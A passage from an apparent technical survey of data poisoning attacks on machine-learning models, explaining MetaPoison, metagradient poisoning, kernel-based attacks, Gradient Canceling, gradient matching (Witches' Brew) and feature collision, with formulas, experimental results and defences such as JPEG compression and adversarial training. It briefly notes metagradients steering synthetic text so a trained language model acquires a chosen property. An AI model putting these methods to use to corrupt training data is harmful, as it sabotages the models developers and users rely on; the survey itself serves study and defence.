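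The same method can cause specific errors. In a test on handwritten digits, to make a logistic-regression classifier read 8s as 3s, the attacker labeled the 8s in the validation set as 3s. A poison fraction below 4% raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%, while the error rate on 3s rose only slightly.

The attack did little to a larger network. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights by adding ten poisons to its 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. They computed the poisons by differentiating through all of the network's layers. Over five random splits of the data, the network's error rose slightly but not significantly. Ten poisons computed against logistic regression on the same task more than doubled its error, from 2% to 4.3%. This is some evidence that the network was harder to poison, but ten poisons made up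 less than 1% of the training set, and it is unclear from this test whether the network resisted poisoning or the attacker's gradients were poor. Muñoz-González and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and leave a systematic evaluation for later.

Unrolling a whole training run remains practical for small models. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses it against regression models. Its algorithm replaces some training points with poisons. At each ascent step, it trains the model from scratch, then moves the poisons' inputs and labels along the hypergradient.

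### Two steps through many networks

An attacker who differentiates through one training run fits the poisons to that run, but the victim's model will start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, found that poisons computed on a single surrogate overfitted to its weights at that stage of training and failed to steer newly initialised networks. Their attack instead uses 24 surrogates at different stages of training and unrolls only two training steps at a time through each.

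MetaPoison is a targeted, clean-label attack. The attacker picks a target, such as one photograph of a bird, and a base class, such as dogs, and then alters some of the dog images in the training set. Each round of the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker copies each surrogate and trains the copy for two steps on data that include the current poisons. (In practice she repeats this over small batches until she has gone through the whole dataset.)
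2. She measures each copy's loss on the target with the label "dog" and averages the 24 losses.
3. She differentiates the average back through the two steps to the pixels of the poisons, and changes the pixels to lower it.
4. She trains the surrogates themselves for one ordinary epoch, and restarts any that have reached the end of their schedule from new random weights.

Over 60 rounds, the poisons are adjusted to work on networks at every stage of training and from many starting points. The perturbation budget allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 255, plus a slight shift in the image's colours.

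Huang and colleagues unroll only two steps, though training takes tens of thousands. They cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from cutting the recursion short falls exponentially with the number of steps kept, as it does in the one-weight example. They also argue that numerical errors accumulate in long unrolls and that a short one is less likely to overfit. But a two-step gradient measures only the poisons' immediate effect. The attack assumes that many small pushes in the same direction add up over the victim's training, and the best evidence for this is that the poisons work.

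Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They first attacked a victim who fine-tunes a pre-trained network that the attacker also has. About 25 poisons, or 0.05% of the training set, were enough for a 100% success rate. Fine-tuning on them pushed the target across the decision boundary, even though the poisons were not next to the target in the network's feature space, as they would be in a feature-collision attack.

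Huang and colleagues also tested the harder case, in which the victim trains a network from random weights. For each pair of classes, they made poisons for ten targets and trained six victim networks on each set. With a poison fraction of 1%, or 500 images, the attack success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across architectures and class pairs. It was 72% for a ResNet20, a 20-layer network, when the targets were birds and the poisons dogs. Success fell most steeply between poison fractions of 1% and 0.1%, although even a single altered dog image occasionally worked. Accuracy on other test images hardly changed until the poison fraction reached 10%. These were the first successful clean-label attacks on networks trained from scratch, so the weak result with ten digit images in 2017 is little evidence of how well networks resist poisoning in general.

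Because the attacker differentiates her objective directly, she can change it without redesigning the attack. In one variant, poisoned bird images made the victim model misclassify another bird as any other class. Someone might use this variant to avoid later recognition by submitting altered photographs of themselves. At a poison fraction of 10%, it succeeded in all trials with birds and 95% of those with aeroplanes. In another variant, the attacker spread the same number of poisons over all ten classes and got the label she had chosen 40–50% of the time.

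Making 500 poisons took about six GPU-hours. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which proposes an attack that needs less computation, equates this work to 8,640 epochs of ordinary training, plus the pre-training of the surrogates. The victims trained for 200 epochs each, so 8,640 epochs would train about 43 victims. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the rest of the training set, the victim's architecture and its training settings, and lacked only the random initial weights and the order of the data. The attack sometimes worked with less knowledge. At a poison fraction of 0.5%, poisons made on a ResNet20 changed the target's label in more than 15% of trials on Google's AutoML service, which hides its models from users.

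### Recomputing the whole run

Engstrom and colleagues went back to differentiating the complete training run. They call the derivative a metagradient, and their algorithm, REPLAY, computes it exactly without storing every set of weights. It saves a few training states and repeats parts of training to recover the others. This works only if the repeated parts give identical results, so the attacker fixes the order of the data and every other random choice.

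In a run with eight states, $s_0$ to $s_7$, REPLAY trains from $s_0$ to $s_4$ and saves $s_4$, continues to $s_6$ and saves it, then takes one more step to $s_7$. It runs the backward recursion through $s_7$ and $s_6$, discards both, recomputes $s_5$ from $s_4$, and continues the recursion. After finishing the second half of the run, it returns to $s_0$ and processes the first half the same way.

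The saved states form a tree. In the example, each stretch of training splits into two, but the user can choose any number $k$. For a run of $T$ steps, REPLAY stores about $k \log_k T$ states and repeats the equivalent of $\log_k T$ full training runs. With about 1,000 steps, splitting in two requires storing about 20 states and retraining ten times, while splitting into 32 requires storing 64 states and retraining twice.

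REPLAY computes metagradients exactly, but when Engstrom and colleagues applied it to standard training, the metagradients were often infinite and generally did not help. They attribute this to the attacker's objective, which can be so jagged that the slope at one point doesn't predict the loss a short distance away. To measure how smooth a training procedure is, they run it on the original data, on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and on data shifted twice as far. The score is near 1 if the weights move in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, and near −1 if they reverse direction.

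Some modest changes to the network raised the score:

- making the layers wider
- using average pooling, which summarises a patch of the image by its mean, in place of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value
- moving the layers that normalise activations so that they come before the non-linear functions
- scaling down the output of the final layer

The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and gradient ascent raised their validation loss much more effectively.

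The poisoning experiment was an indiscriminate attack on a small residual network trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker used another 10,000 images for validation and could not see the standard 10,000 test images. She could replace 1,000 of the training images (2.5%). At each step she trained a new model from random weights on freshly shuffled data, computed the metagradient, and changed each pixel and label value of the poisons by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the validation loss. The attack lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reached on the clean data. Gradient Canceling, an earlier attack that chooses a bad model and then builds data to produce it, lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same limits.

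Accuracy fell by more than five times the poison fraction. Engstrom and colleagues remark that earlier attacks on deep networks struggled to lower accuracy by more than the poison fraction. But this attacker knew the full training set and the training procedure, and the poisons only had to be valid images with valid labels. There was no perturbation budget, and labels didn't have to match the images.

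The attacker had some control over the training procedure in this experiment, since the victim used the smoothed version. A real victim has no reason to do so. Engstrom and colleagues therefore added the same poisons to the training set of an ordinary, unsmoothed counterpart, and accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This drop was about 70% as large as the one with the smoothed version. It is a better guide to what an attacker could do, although the two procedures were still very similar.

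The result also weakens the case against long unrolls. Huang and colleagues expected that differentiating through a full training run would produce noisy gradients and poisons fitted to one network. Smoothing seems to deal with the noise, and training a new model at each ascent step exposes the poisons to many random initializations, much as MetaPoison's restarts do. The two attacks have different goals, so we can't tell which approach is better by comparing their success rates.

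Engstrom and colleagues give no total computing time for the poisoning. Each metagradient needs the repeated training runs as well as a backward pass through the training steps, which already contain backward passes. This outer pass takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass and can't use much of the specialised software that speeds up normal training. The ascent steps also have to run one after another. The same paper uses metagradients to select training data for a language model with two billion weights, so the method is not limited to small networks, but the paper's poisoning results are all on CIFAR-10.

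*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026), a follow-up, applies the technique to text. Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so the method uses one language model to write training examples and metagradients to score them. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce high-scoring examples, so that another model trained on them acquires a chosen property. This can be any property the user can express as a differentiable function of the trained model. The paper presents the method as a way to control what synthetic data teach, but the mathematics doesn't restrict it to properties the model's developer would want.

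### Replacing the network with a kernel model

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, avoid the training steps altogether by computing poisons on a model with a closed-form solution. The method rests on a theoretical result about very wide networks. As the layers become wider, gradient descent changes each weight less, and in the limit the network behaves like a kernel model with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. The kernel $K(x, x')$ measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's prediction for the other. With squared error as the loss, the average prediction of such networks on the validation inputs after training for time $t$ is

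$$f_t = K_{vn}\, K_{nn}^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\rho K_{nn} t}\right) Y$$

Here $K_{nn}$ holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, $K_{vn}$ holds those between validation and training inputs, and $Y$ contains the training labels. The bracket is zero at the start of training and approaches the identity matrix as $t$ grows, so the expression approaches the exact solution of the kernel problem. The attacker can differentiate the expression with respect to the training images at any $t$, so she doesn't have to assume that training has converged. The expression doesn't depend on a particular set of weights, because it averages over all random initialisations.

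Yuan and Wu consider an unusual attacker, a data owner who wants to make published images useless to anyone who trains on them without permission. The owner can alter every image, so the poison fraction is 100%, but the images must still look normal and keep their labels. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255, the attack cut test accuracy from 92% to 33% for a ResNet18 and from 93% to 38% for a DenseNet121. The attacker used neither architecture to compute the poisons.

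Results for different values of $t$ show how much early stopping matters. Poisons computed for $t = 8$ cut the ResNet18's accuracy to 33%. Poisons computed for infinite $t$, where the kernel model has converged, left it at 81%, because they would take effect at a stage of training that the victim never reaches.

The amount of computation depends on the number of training images rather than the number of weights, since the attacker has to invert $K_{nn}$. Yuan and Wu split CIFAR-10 into blocks of 4,000 images and solved each block separately, which took about five hours in total. Smaller blocks are faster, but the perturbations have much less effect when fewer are computed together. In tests with a fully connected surrogate, blocks of 4,000 lowered the ResNet18's accuracy to 40%, blocks of 100 only to 80%, and single images to 90%, barely below its clean accuracy.

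They also need to cover most of the training set. When Yuan and Wu poisoned only part of it, accuracy did not fall much, because the networks learned from the clean remainder. The attack therefore isn't an alternative to metagradient poisoning, which did its damage with 2.5% of the data but could change those images completely.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, re-examined the kernel attack alongside seven others with the same purpose. They fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 images protected by each. The kernel attack reduced test accuracy to 55%, and five of the others lowered it further. The strongest reduced it to 31% by adding noise that drives the training loss toward zero, so that the model appears to have nothing left to learn. The kernel attack is also slow, taking 5.2 hours in a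 comparison they cite, while a rival method took half an hour.

A victim who suspects the data can undo most of the protection through adversarial training, which means perturbing each training image to maximise the loss and training on the result. This brought accuracy back to 83%, compared with about 85% on clean data. Hapuarachchi and Xiong review earlier studies in which simpler measures also worked. JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale weakened the attack, and one study raised accuracy from 41% to 82% by estimating the added patterns with a linear model and removing them.

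This may be because the perturbations are very regular. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted a logistic regression to the pixels of the training images, and it fitted 48% of the labels on clean images and 99.8% on poisoned ones. The poisons evidently add a simple pattern for each class, and a network can use that pattern to fit the labels without learning much about what the objects look like. Clean test images lack the pattern, so the network fails on them. A developer could use the same regularity to spot the poisoned data before training, but this check doesn't catch every attack of this type. Another method, which builds its noise from autoregressive patterns, cut the ResNet50's accuracy to 58%, yet the logistic regression fitted its images no better than clean ones.

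## Poisons built to produce a chosen gradient or a chosen model

Gradient ascent takes a lot of computation because the attacker must work out how training would respond to each change in the poisons. She can avoid this by deciding in advance what training should do, such as end at certain weights or take a step in a certain direction. Training follows gradients, so she then only has to find data with gradients that produce this result. The search still uses the mixed derivative $\nabla_x \nabla_w L$, but it needs neither the inverse Hessian nor a backward pass through the training steps. Mei and Zhu's attacker also chose the victim's final weights, but their method still differentiated the trained solution.

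### Cancelling the clean gradient

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, study an attack called Gradient Canceling. The attacker first picks weights $w$ that classify badly. Training can end at these weights only if the gradient of the training loss is zero there. The clean data have a nonzero average gradient $\bar g_c$ at the chosen weights, since training on clean data alone would lead elsewhere, and the poisons have to cancel it:

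$$\bar g_c(w) + \varepsilon\,\bar g_p(w) = 0$$

Here $\bar g_p$ is the average gradient of the poisons and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisons per clean point, so $\varepsilon = 1$ means a poison fraction of 50%. The attacker starts with copies of random clean images, keeps their labels, and adjusts their pixels by gradient descent to shrink the squared length of the left-hand side. The weights stay fixed, so she trains no models while crafting the poisons, and each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

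If the model is convex, a zero gradient at the chosen weights ensures that the victim's training finds them, but a neural network's training may end at different weights.

### How many poisons the chosen weights require

A logistic regression with a single weight shows when the poisons can cancel the clean gradient. Its loss on a point $x$ with label $y$ of +1 or −1, and the derivative of that loss, are

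$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-ywx}\right), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dw} = \frac{-yx}{1 + e^{ywx}}$$

Suppose every clean point has $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and the attacker wants training to end at $w = -1$, which misclassifies all of them. At that weight, each clean point has a gradient of $-1/(1 + e^{-1}) = -0.731$. This would push the weight up, so the poisons need positive gradients to cancel it. A poison at $x = s$ with label −1 has the gradient $s/(1 + e^s)$, which peaks at 0.278 when $s = 1.28$ and falls to 0.03 by $s = 5$. The model with $w = -1$ already classifies this poison as −1, with more confidence the farther out it lies, so a distant poison has almost no loss left to reduce. Wherever the poisons are placed, the attacker therefore needs at least 0.731/0.278, or about 2.6, of them per clean point, which makes them at least 72% of the training set.

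A weight of zero is much easier to reach. At that weight, the model gives both labels a probability of one half, so it performs at chance level. Each clean point has a gradient of −0.5, while a poison at $x = s$ has a gradient of $s/2$, which grows without limit as $s$ increases. With 1,000 clean points, a single poison at $x = 1{,}000$ cancels their combined gradient.

Weights just below zero still misclassify every clean point, but with little confidence, and the attacker needs few poisons to reach them. For $w = -0.1$ she needs 19 poisons per 100 clean points, placed near 12.8. For $w = -0.01$ she needs about 2, placed near 128. All three negative weights make the same errors, so in this example a bad model is hard to reach because of its confidence.

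Lu and colleagues prove the general version for two-class logistic regression with any number of features. If poisons may lie anywhere, the chosen weights are reachable only when

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{w^\top \bar g_c(w)}{0.278}$$

When the numerator is negative, meaning that the clean data alone would make the weights larger, arbitrarily few poisons are enough. Limits on the poisons can only raise this threshold. Other common classification losses, such as the SVM's hinge loss, have thresholds of the same kind.

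Linear regression has no threshold, because the gradient of the squared error has no upper limit. In the earlier least-squares example, ten clean points gave a weight of 1. An attacker who can choose the label can add one poison at $x = 1$ with label −21, which changes the weight to (10 − 21)/11 = −1. Lu and colleagues attacked a regression on synthetic data and produced the same chosen line with every number of poisons they tried, but the fewer poisons they used, the farther each one lay from the clean data.

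Real inputs usually have a limited range, which can rule out such distant points. If the poisons in the logistic example must lie between −1 and 1, each poison's gradient is at most 0.5 at any weight of zero or below. Each clean point's gradient has a size of at least 0.5 at those weights, so the attacker needs as many poisons as clean points just to reach chance level.

### From damaged weights to poisoned images

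To find bad weights, Lu and colleagues move a trained model's weights a limited distance in a direction that raises the loss. A longer move does more damage but usually requires more poisons. They prepare several damaged models, discard those with thresholds above the attacker's budget, run Gradient Canceling on the rest, and keep the one that lowers validation accuracy most.

The attack was tested on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy were lost after retraining from scratch. The last column shows the results for the stronger of two rival attacks.

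| Victim and data | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop at the chosen weights | Drop with 3 poisons per 100 clean images | Drop with 10 per 100 | Drop with 100 per 100 | Rival attack, 3 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.4 | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 3.3 |
| Three-layer network, digits | 98.0 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 2.8 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.1 | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 2.0 |
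| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 5.5 |

Most of these runs did a lot of damage with far fewer poisons than the threshold. Lu and colleagues calculate a threshold of 1.15 poisons per clean image for the logistic regression, but 0.1 per clean image produced 90% of the intended drop. The threshold is for reaching the chosen weights exactly, and an attacker who falls short may still reach other weights that are nearly as bad. The single-weight example suggests that less confident weights are easier to reach, and the experiments support this. When Lu and colleagues halved the chosen weights of the logistic regression, which leaves its predictions unchanged, the drop with 3 poisons per 100 clean images rose from 23 to 44 points.

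The thresholds reported for these experiments are also not strict limits, because they come from a two-class formula and the data have ten or more classes. Lu and colleagues preferred that formula because it predicted the results better, but the limit they prove for ten classes is about four times lower. In one of their tests, the two-class formula gave a threshold of 2.33 poisons per clean image for a digit classifier that another attack had produced with only one per clean image.

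Requiring the poisons to be valid images mattered more. Pixel values normally lie in a fixed range, and an attacker who can only upload ordinary image files can't exceed it. When Lu and colleagues clipped the digit poisons to the range of the clean data, the drop for logistic regression with 3 poisons per 100 shrank from about 23 points to 11, and the drop for the convolutional network shrank from 9.6 to 5.9. Lu and colleagues published no clipped results for CIFAR-10, but in 2025 Engstrom and colleagues found a drop of less than one point there with valid images. They attribute the gap between this result and the 13.7 points in the table to the pixel limit.

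The two tests also differed because Engstrom and colleagues used a smaller network and replaced clean images instead of adding poisons, although Lu and colleagues had found that replacement made almost no difference on digits. Metagradient poisoning cut accuracy by 14 points under the same limits, so some valid images can do serious damage, but Gradient Canceling didn't find them.

Extreme poisons are also easier to remove. Lu and colleagues tested Sever, a defence that discards training points with unusual gradients, on logistic regression with 3 poisons per 100 clean images. Sever reduced the damage from about 23 points to 13 for extreme poisons, but only from 11.3 points to 9.7 for clipped ones.

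### Adding one poison at a time

Gradient Canceling optimises a fixed number of poisons together and doesn't guarantee that they will produce the chosen weights. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, give such a guarantee for convex models. Their attacker also starts with a chosen model, but she adds poisons one at a time:

1. She trains a model on the clean data and the poisons so far.
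2. She searches for the input and label on which this model's loss exceeds the chosen model's loss by the largest amount.
3. She adds that point to the poisons and returns to the first step.

Each new poison is the input and label for which the current model's loss most exceeds the chosen model's. Suya and colleagues measure the distance between the two models by this largest difference in loss over all possible inputs and labels. They prove that after $T$ poisons the distance is at most of order $(\log T)/T$, so it approaches zero as the attacker adds more. The proof treats each poison as one round of an online learning problem, in which a learner chooses a model and then sees the next point. It uses known limits on how far the learner's total loss can exceed that of the best fixed model.

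The guarantee requires a convex loss with a suitable penalty on the weights, and a chosen model that some training set could produce. The bound is tighter when the chosen model has a low loss on the clean data, so an attacker should look for a model that makes the errors she wants but fits the rest of the data well.

Suya and colleagues also derive a minimum number of poisons. If training ends at the chosen weights $w_p$, then no other weights $w$ can have a lower total loss on the clean data and poisons combined. Any advantage that $w$ has on the clean data must therefore be made up by the poisons, and each poison can contribute at most the largest difference in loss on a single point. Without a penalty on the weights, the number of poisons $N_p$ satisfies

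$$N_p \ge \frac{L(w_p) - L(w)}{\max_{x,y}\left[\ell(w; x, y) - \ell(w_p; x, y)\right]}$$

where $L$ is the total loss on the clean data. In the single-weight logistic example, comparing −1 with a weight just above it gives the familiar 2.6 poisons per clean point. This bound works for any convex loss, but the attacker has to find the largest difference in loss to calculate it. Suya and colleagues could do this for SVMs but not reliably for logistic regression.

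In their main experiment, classifiers predicted from census data whether a person had a high income. The attacker wanted everyone in a particular cluster of low-income people labeled as high-income. The clean model correctly classified everyone in each of the three clusters they tested. After the attacker added between 1,866 and about 2,163 poisons to the 15,682 training examples, an SVM correctly classified at most 0.5% of each cluster. With the same chosen models and numbers of poisons, the earlier KKT attack left accuracy on the clusters between 7% and 20%. Suya and colleagues' attack used only 12–16% more poisons than the calculated minimum, so no attack that produces the same models could use far fewer.

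The attack was less efficient at raising errors overall. To lower an SVM's accuracy on the digits 1 and 7 from 98.9% to 94.6%, the attacker had to add 1,737 poisons to 13,007 clean images, about twice the calculated minimum. The attacker knew all the clean data and could give the poisons any labels and any features in the input space. Retraining for every new point is manageable for linear models, but Lu and colleagues say it takes a lot of computation. The guarantee also doesn't extend to neural networks.

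### Turning a malicious gradient into images

An attacker who can intervene during training can choose each weight update instead of the final weights. In federated learning, a malicious participant can send the server any gradient, and these Byzantine attacks can make a network useless. An attacker who supplies images has less freedom. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while a small network may have over a million weights, so most possible gradients cannot come from any single image.

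Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how much of the damage from malicious gradients an attacker can reproduce with images. They used gradient inversion, which other researchers developed to reconstruct private training images from the gradients that participants share. In a privacy attack, the gradient came from a real image, but a malicious gradient comes from no image, so the attacker has to settle for an image whose gradient is the closest match she can find.

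At each training step, the attacker computes gradients on her own clean images at the victim's current weights and uses them to choose a malicious gradient. She then optimises a few images until their gradients come close to producing it, and adds these images to the victim's next batch. Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the batch's average gradient so that the step raises the loss. The orthogonal attack makes that average perpendicular to the clean gradient so that training stalls. "Little is Enough", designed to escape defences that discard unusual gradients, shifts each coordinate of the average clean gradient by a multiple of how much the clean gradients vary in that coordinate.

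When the attacker sent gradients directly, all three attacks reduced a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to about 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing. When the attacker had to use images instead, those based on the Little is Enough attack made training collapse in three of four runs with 1% poisons in each batch and ordinary gradient descent. These images and their labels were valid, but the images did not have to look natural or match their labels. Images based on the other two attacks slowed training only slightly at the same poison fraction.

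Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's updates, prevented the collapse. When poisons made up 10% of each batch, gradient-ascent images delayed the network's best accuracy from epoch 4 to epoch 19 and lowered it from 67% to 64%. A small vision transformer trained with an Adam-like optimiser collapsed under some of the attacks, but only with more poisons.

Bouaziz and colleagues also tested Multi-Krum, which averages only the gradients that lie closest to one another. They set it to tolerate up to 10% malicious gradients. With 5% poisons, it still let in about 91% of the images based on Little is Enough, and accuracy dropped sharply. But it usually made training more robust, and poisons that got through often did little harm.

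The attacker in these experiments sees the victim's weights at every step, knows the optimiser, has clean data from the same source, and inserts new poisons each time. Poisoning 1% of each batch adds up to about one new poison for every two clean images over 50 epochs, so it isn't comparable with poisoning 1% of a fixed dataset. Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now and present it as a worst case. The attack was most effective when pixels could take any value and least effective when each poison had to stay close to a real image.

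### Matching the gradient of one target

Most attackers can add data only once, before training begins. *Witches' Brew* shows how such an attacker can use a chosen gradient to change the prediction for a single target. Adding a photograph of a particular otter to the training set with the label "dog" would be the simplest way to make a network call that otter a dog. A clean-label attacker can't mislabel images, but she can alter real dog photographs so that their combined gradient resembles the one the mislabelled otter would produce.

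Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and $g_p$ the sum of the poisons' gradients with their own correct labels. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{g_t^\top g_p}{\lVert g_t \rVert\,\lVert g_p \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The objective leaves out their lengths because these vary too much during training for any set of poisons to match throughout.

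Aligned gradients help the attacker because of how a training step works. If the victim's weights change by $-\rho g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the whole training loss, the loss on the mislabelled target changes by approximately

$$-\rho\, g^\top g_t = -\rho\,\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert g_t \rVert \cos\varphi$$

This is negative whenever the angle $\varphi$ between the gradients is less than 90 degrees. The victim's training then lowers the attacker's loss, provided the steps are short enough that the curvature of the loss doesn't cancel the decrease. *Witches' Brew* proves that if the steps are this short and the cosine of $\varphi$ stays above some positive number, the gradient of the attacker's loss approaches zero. Training therefore ends at a stationary point of that loss, where the loss may still be too high to change the label.

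The proof assumes alignment throughout training, but the attacker optimises it at only one set of weights, those of a network already trained on clean data. The proof also concerns the gradient of the whole training set, to which the poisons contribute only a small part. The experiments give some evidence that the alignment carries over to the victim's training. In a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the average cosine between the victim's gradients and the target gradient stayed positive throughout training, whereas without poisons it became negative after an initial phase.

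Each step of the attack differentiates only the poisons' gradients. The attacker doesn't unroll any training steps, use the rest of the dataset or retrain the surrogate, so the attack needs much less computation than MetaPoison. This leaves room for restarts. She runs 250 optimisation steps from each of eight random starting perturbations and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

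Victims usually augment their data by randomly shifting, cropping and flipping each image, which can destroy the attacker's perturbation. The attacker therefore applies the same kinds of random changes at every step and differentiates through them. On CIFAR-10, with a poison fraction of 1% and pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255, the attack success rate was 100% when neither side used augmentation. The rate fell to 32.5% when only the victim used augmentation, and recovered to 91% when both did.

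The main tests used ten randomly chosen targets and trained eight victim models from scratch for each. Under the same limits, the attack succeeded against a ResNet-18 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Replacing the gradient objective with feature collision, which suits victims with a nearly fixed feature extractor, gave a success rate of about 1%.

On a stricter public benchmark, which has 100 fixed cases and limits pixel changes to 8, the attack succeeded in 45% of cases against a ResNet-18, and in 55% when the attacker used four surrogates. The four older attacks in the comparison, including two backdoors, never succeeded against this network. Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 worked against 8% of VGG11 networks, which have a different design. Using a mix of six surrogates, including VGG11, raised this to 35%.

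The attack also works on ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs. Poisoning 0.05% of them, or several hundred images, with pixel changes of at most 8 made a newly trained ResNet-18 misclassify the target in 80% of trials. The attacker can use a public pre-trained network instead of training one on ImageNet. Making the poisons took under four GPU-hours, while *Witches' Brew* estimates that MetaPoison would take more than 500 GPU-days. Results were weaker against Google's AutoML service. Even with pixel changes of up to 32, the attacker's label came first in only one of five runs, although it was among the top five predictions in all of them.

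Lu and colleagues adapted this objective to indiscriminate attacks; it is the competing method in the last column of the table above. They point out that matching a direction doesn't lead training to any particular weights. On a simple regression problem, direction matching produced a different line for each number of poisons, while Gradient Canceling always produced the chosen line. A targeted attacker doesn't need particular weights, only a network that mislabels the target.

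### Many views of one object

*Witches' Brew* tests the victim on the same photograph the attacker used, but a real camera would capture the object from other angles and in other light. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) first ran the cosine attack with one photograph of a car and tested it on photographs from all around the car. The attack usually worked only on views close to the attacker's photograph.

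They then gave the attacker ten photographs from different angles and changed the objective to account for gradient length. Clean-label poisons start as correctly labelled images that the network already classifies well, so their gradients tend to be short. The target's gradient is long because its label is wrong. Even poisons whose gradients point in the right direction may therefore move the weights too little to outweigh the clean data. The new objective multiplies the cosine distance $\mathcal{B}$ by the squared Euclidean distance between the average poison gradient and the average target gradient, so minimising it pushes the poison gradient towards the target gradient in both direction and length. The attacker also retrains the surrogate on the current poisons several times during the optimisation.

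The tests used 20 cars, each photographed about 100 times as it rotated through a full circle. Chen and colleagues measured success on photographs the attacker had not seen. On CIFAR-10, with a poison fraction of 1% and pixel changes of at most 16, the new objective raised the average success rate over four architectures from 64% to 83%. Much of this gain came from one small convolutional network, where success rose from 30% to 76%. For a ResNet-18, it rose from 82% to 90%. Even the cosine objective thus handled unseen angles fairly well once the attacker had ten photographs.

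On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the new objective succeeded 56% of the time and the cosine objective 48%. Euclidean distance alone succeeded 17% of the time, although it had worked well on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues also photographed five other objects in two scenes, varying the viewpoint, background and lighting. Given 20 photographs of an object, the attacker succeeded on 55% of the remaining ones. On the full ImageNet dataset, the success rate was 99% for a car and 100% for another object, but each figure comes from a single trial, so the variation between trials is unknown.

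The new objective also helped when the attacker targeted only one fixed photograph. On the benchmark used by *Witches' Brew*, it succeeded 52% of the time against a ResNet-18 with a single surrogate, compared with 45% before. Retraining the surrogate lowered this to 38%, and Chen and colleagues do not establish why.

Wrong guesses about the victim's augmentation still weakened the attack considerably. In the tests with cars on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 90% to 34% when the attacker prepared for augmentation that the victim did not use. The rate was 63% when the victim used augmentation and the attacker ignored it, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the victim uses augmentation is better off ignoring it.

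Simple processing of the training images was even more effective. Compressing them as JPEGs reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to below 1%, but lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 84%. Storing each pixel with fewer bits reduced the success rate to 2.5% and accuracy to 89%. Chen and colleagues did not test poisons designed to survive this processing, so these figures may overstate the protection against an attacker who expects it.

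Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect training and adds noise to the gradients, offers protection with a greater loss of accuracy. In *Witches' Brew*, bringing the attack's success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10 lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20 points.

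## Feature collision: placing a poison next to the target

Gradient matching is meant to control how the victim's weights move during training, while feature collision, an older attack, works only with feature vectors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from a photograph of the base class, such as a frog, and alter it slightly until a pre-trained network gives it almost the same features as the target, such as one particular aeroplane. A person still sees a frog and labels it as one. If the victim's model learns to classify this point in feature space as a frog, it will probably classify the aeroplane as a frog too.

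The attacker has to know the feature extractor and its weights, but not the victim's training data. It is plausible that the attacker knows the extractor when the victim builds on a public pre-trained network.

### The objective and its two steps

Let $f(x)$ be the feature vector of image $x$, taken from the layer just before the head. For a target $t$ and a base image $b$, the poison is

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

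The first term pulls the poison toward the target in feature space, and the second keeps it close to the base image in pixel space. A larger $\beta$ makes the poison look more like the base image but leaves it farther from the target in feature space.

The algorithm starts at $x = b$ and alternates two steps. The forward step is ordinary gradient descent on the feature distance, with step size $\lambda$:

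$$\hat{x} = x - \lambda \nabla_x \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2$$

The backward step then moves the image part of the way back to the base:

$$x = \frac{\hat{x} + \lambda\beta\, b}{1 + \lambda\beta}$$

This is a weighted average of the two images. If $\lambda\beta = 0.25$, the new image is 80% $\hat{x}$ and 20% base. The attacker can also replace the backward step with a hard limit, clipping every pixel that differs too much from its original value. Neither version requires training a model, so each step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

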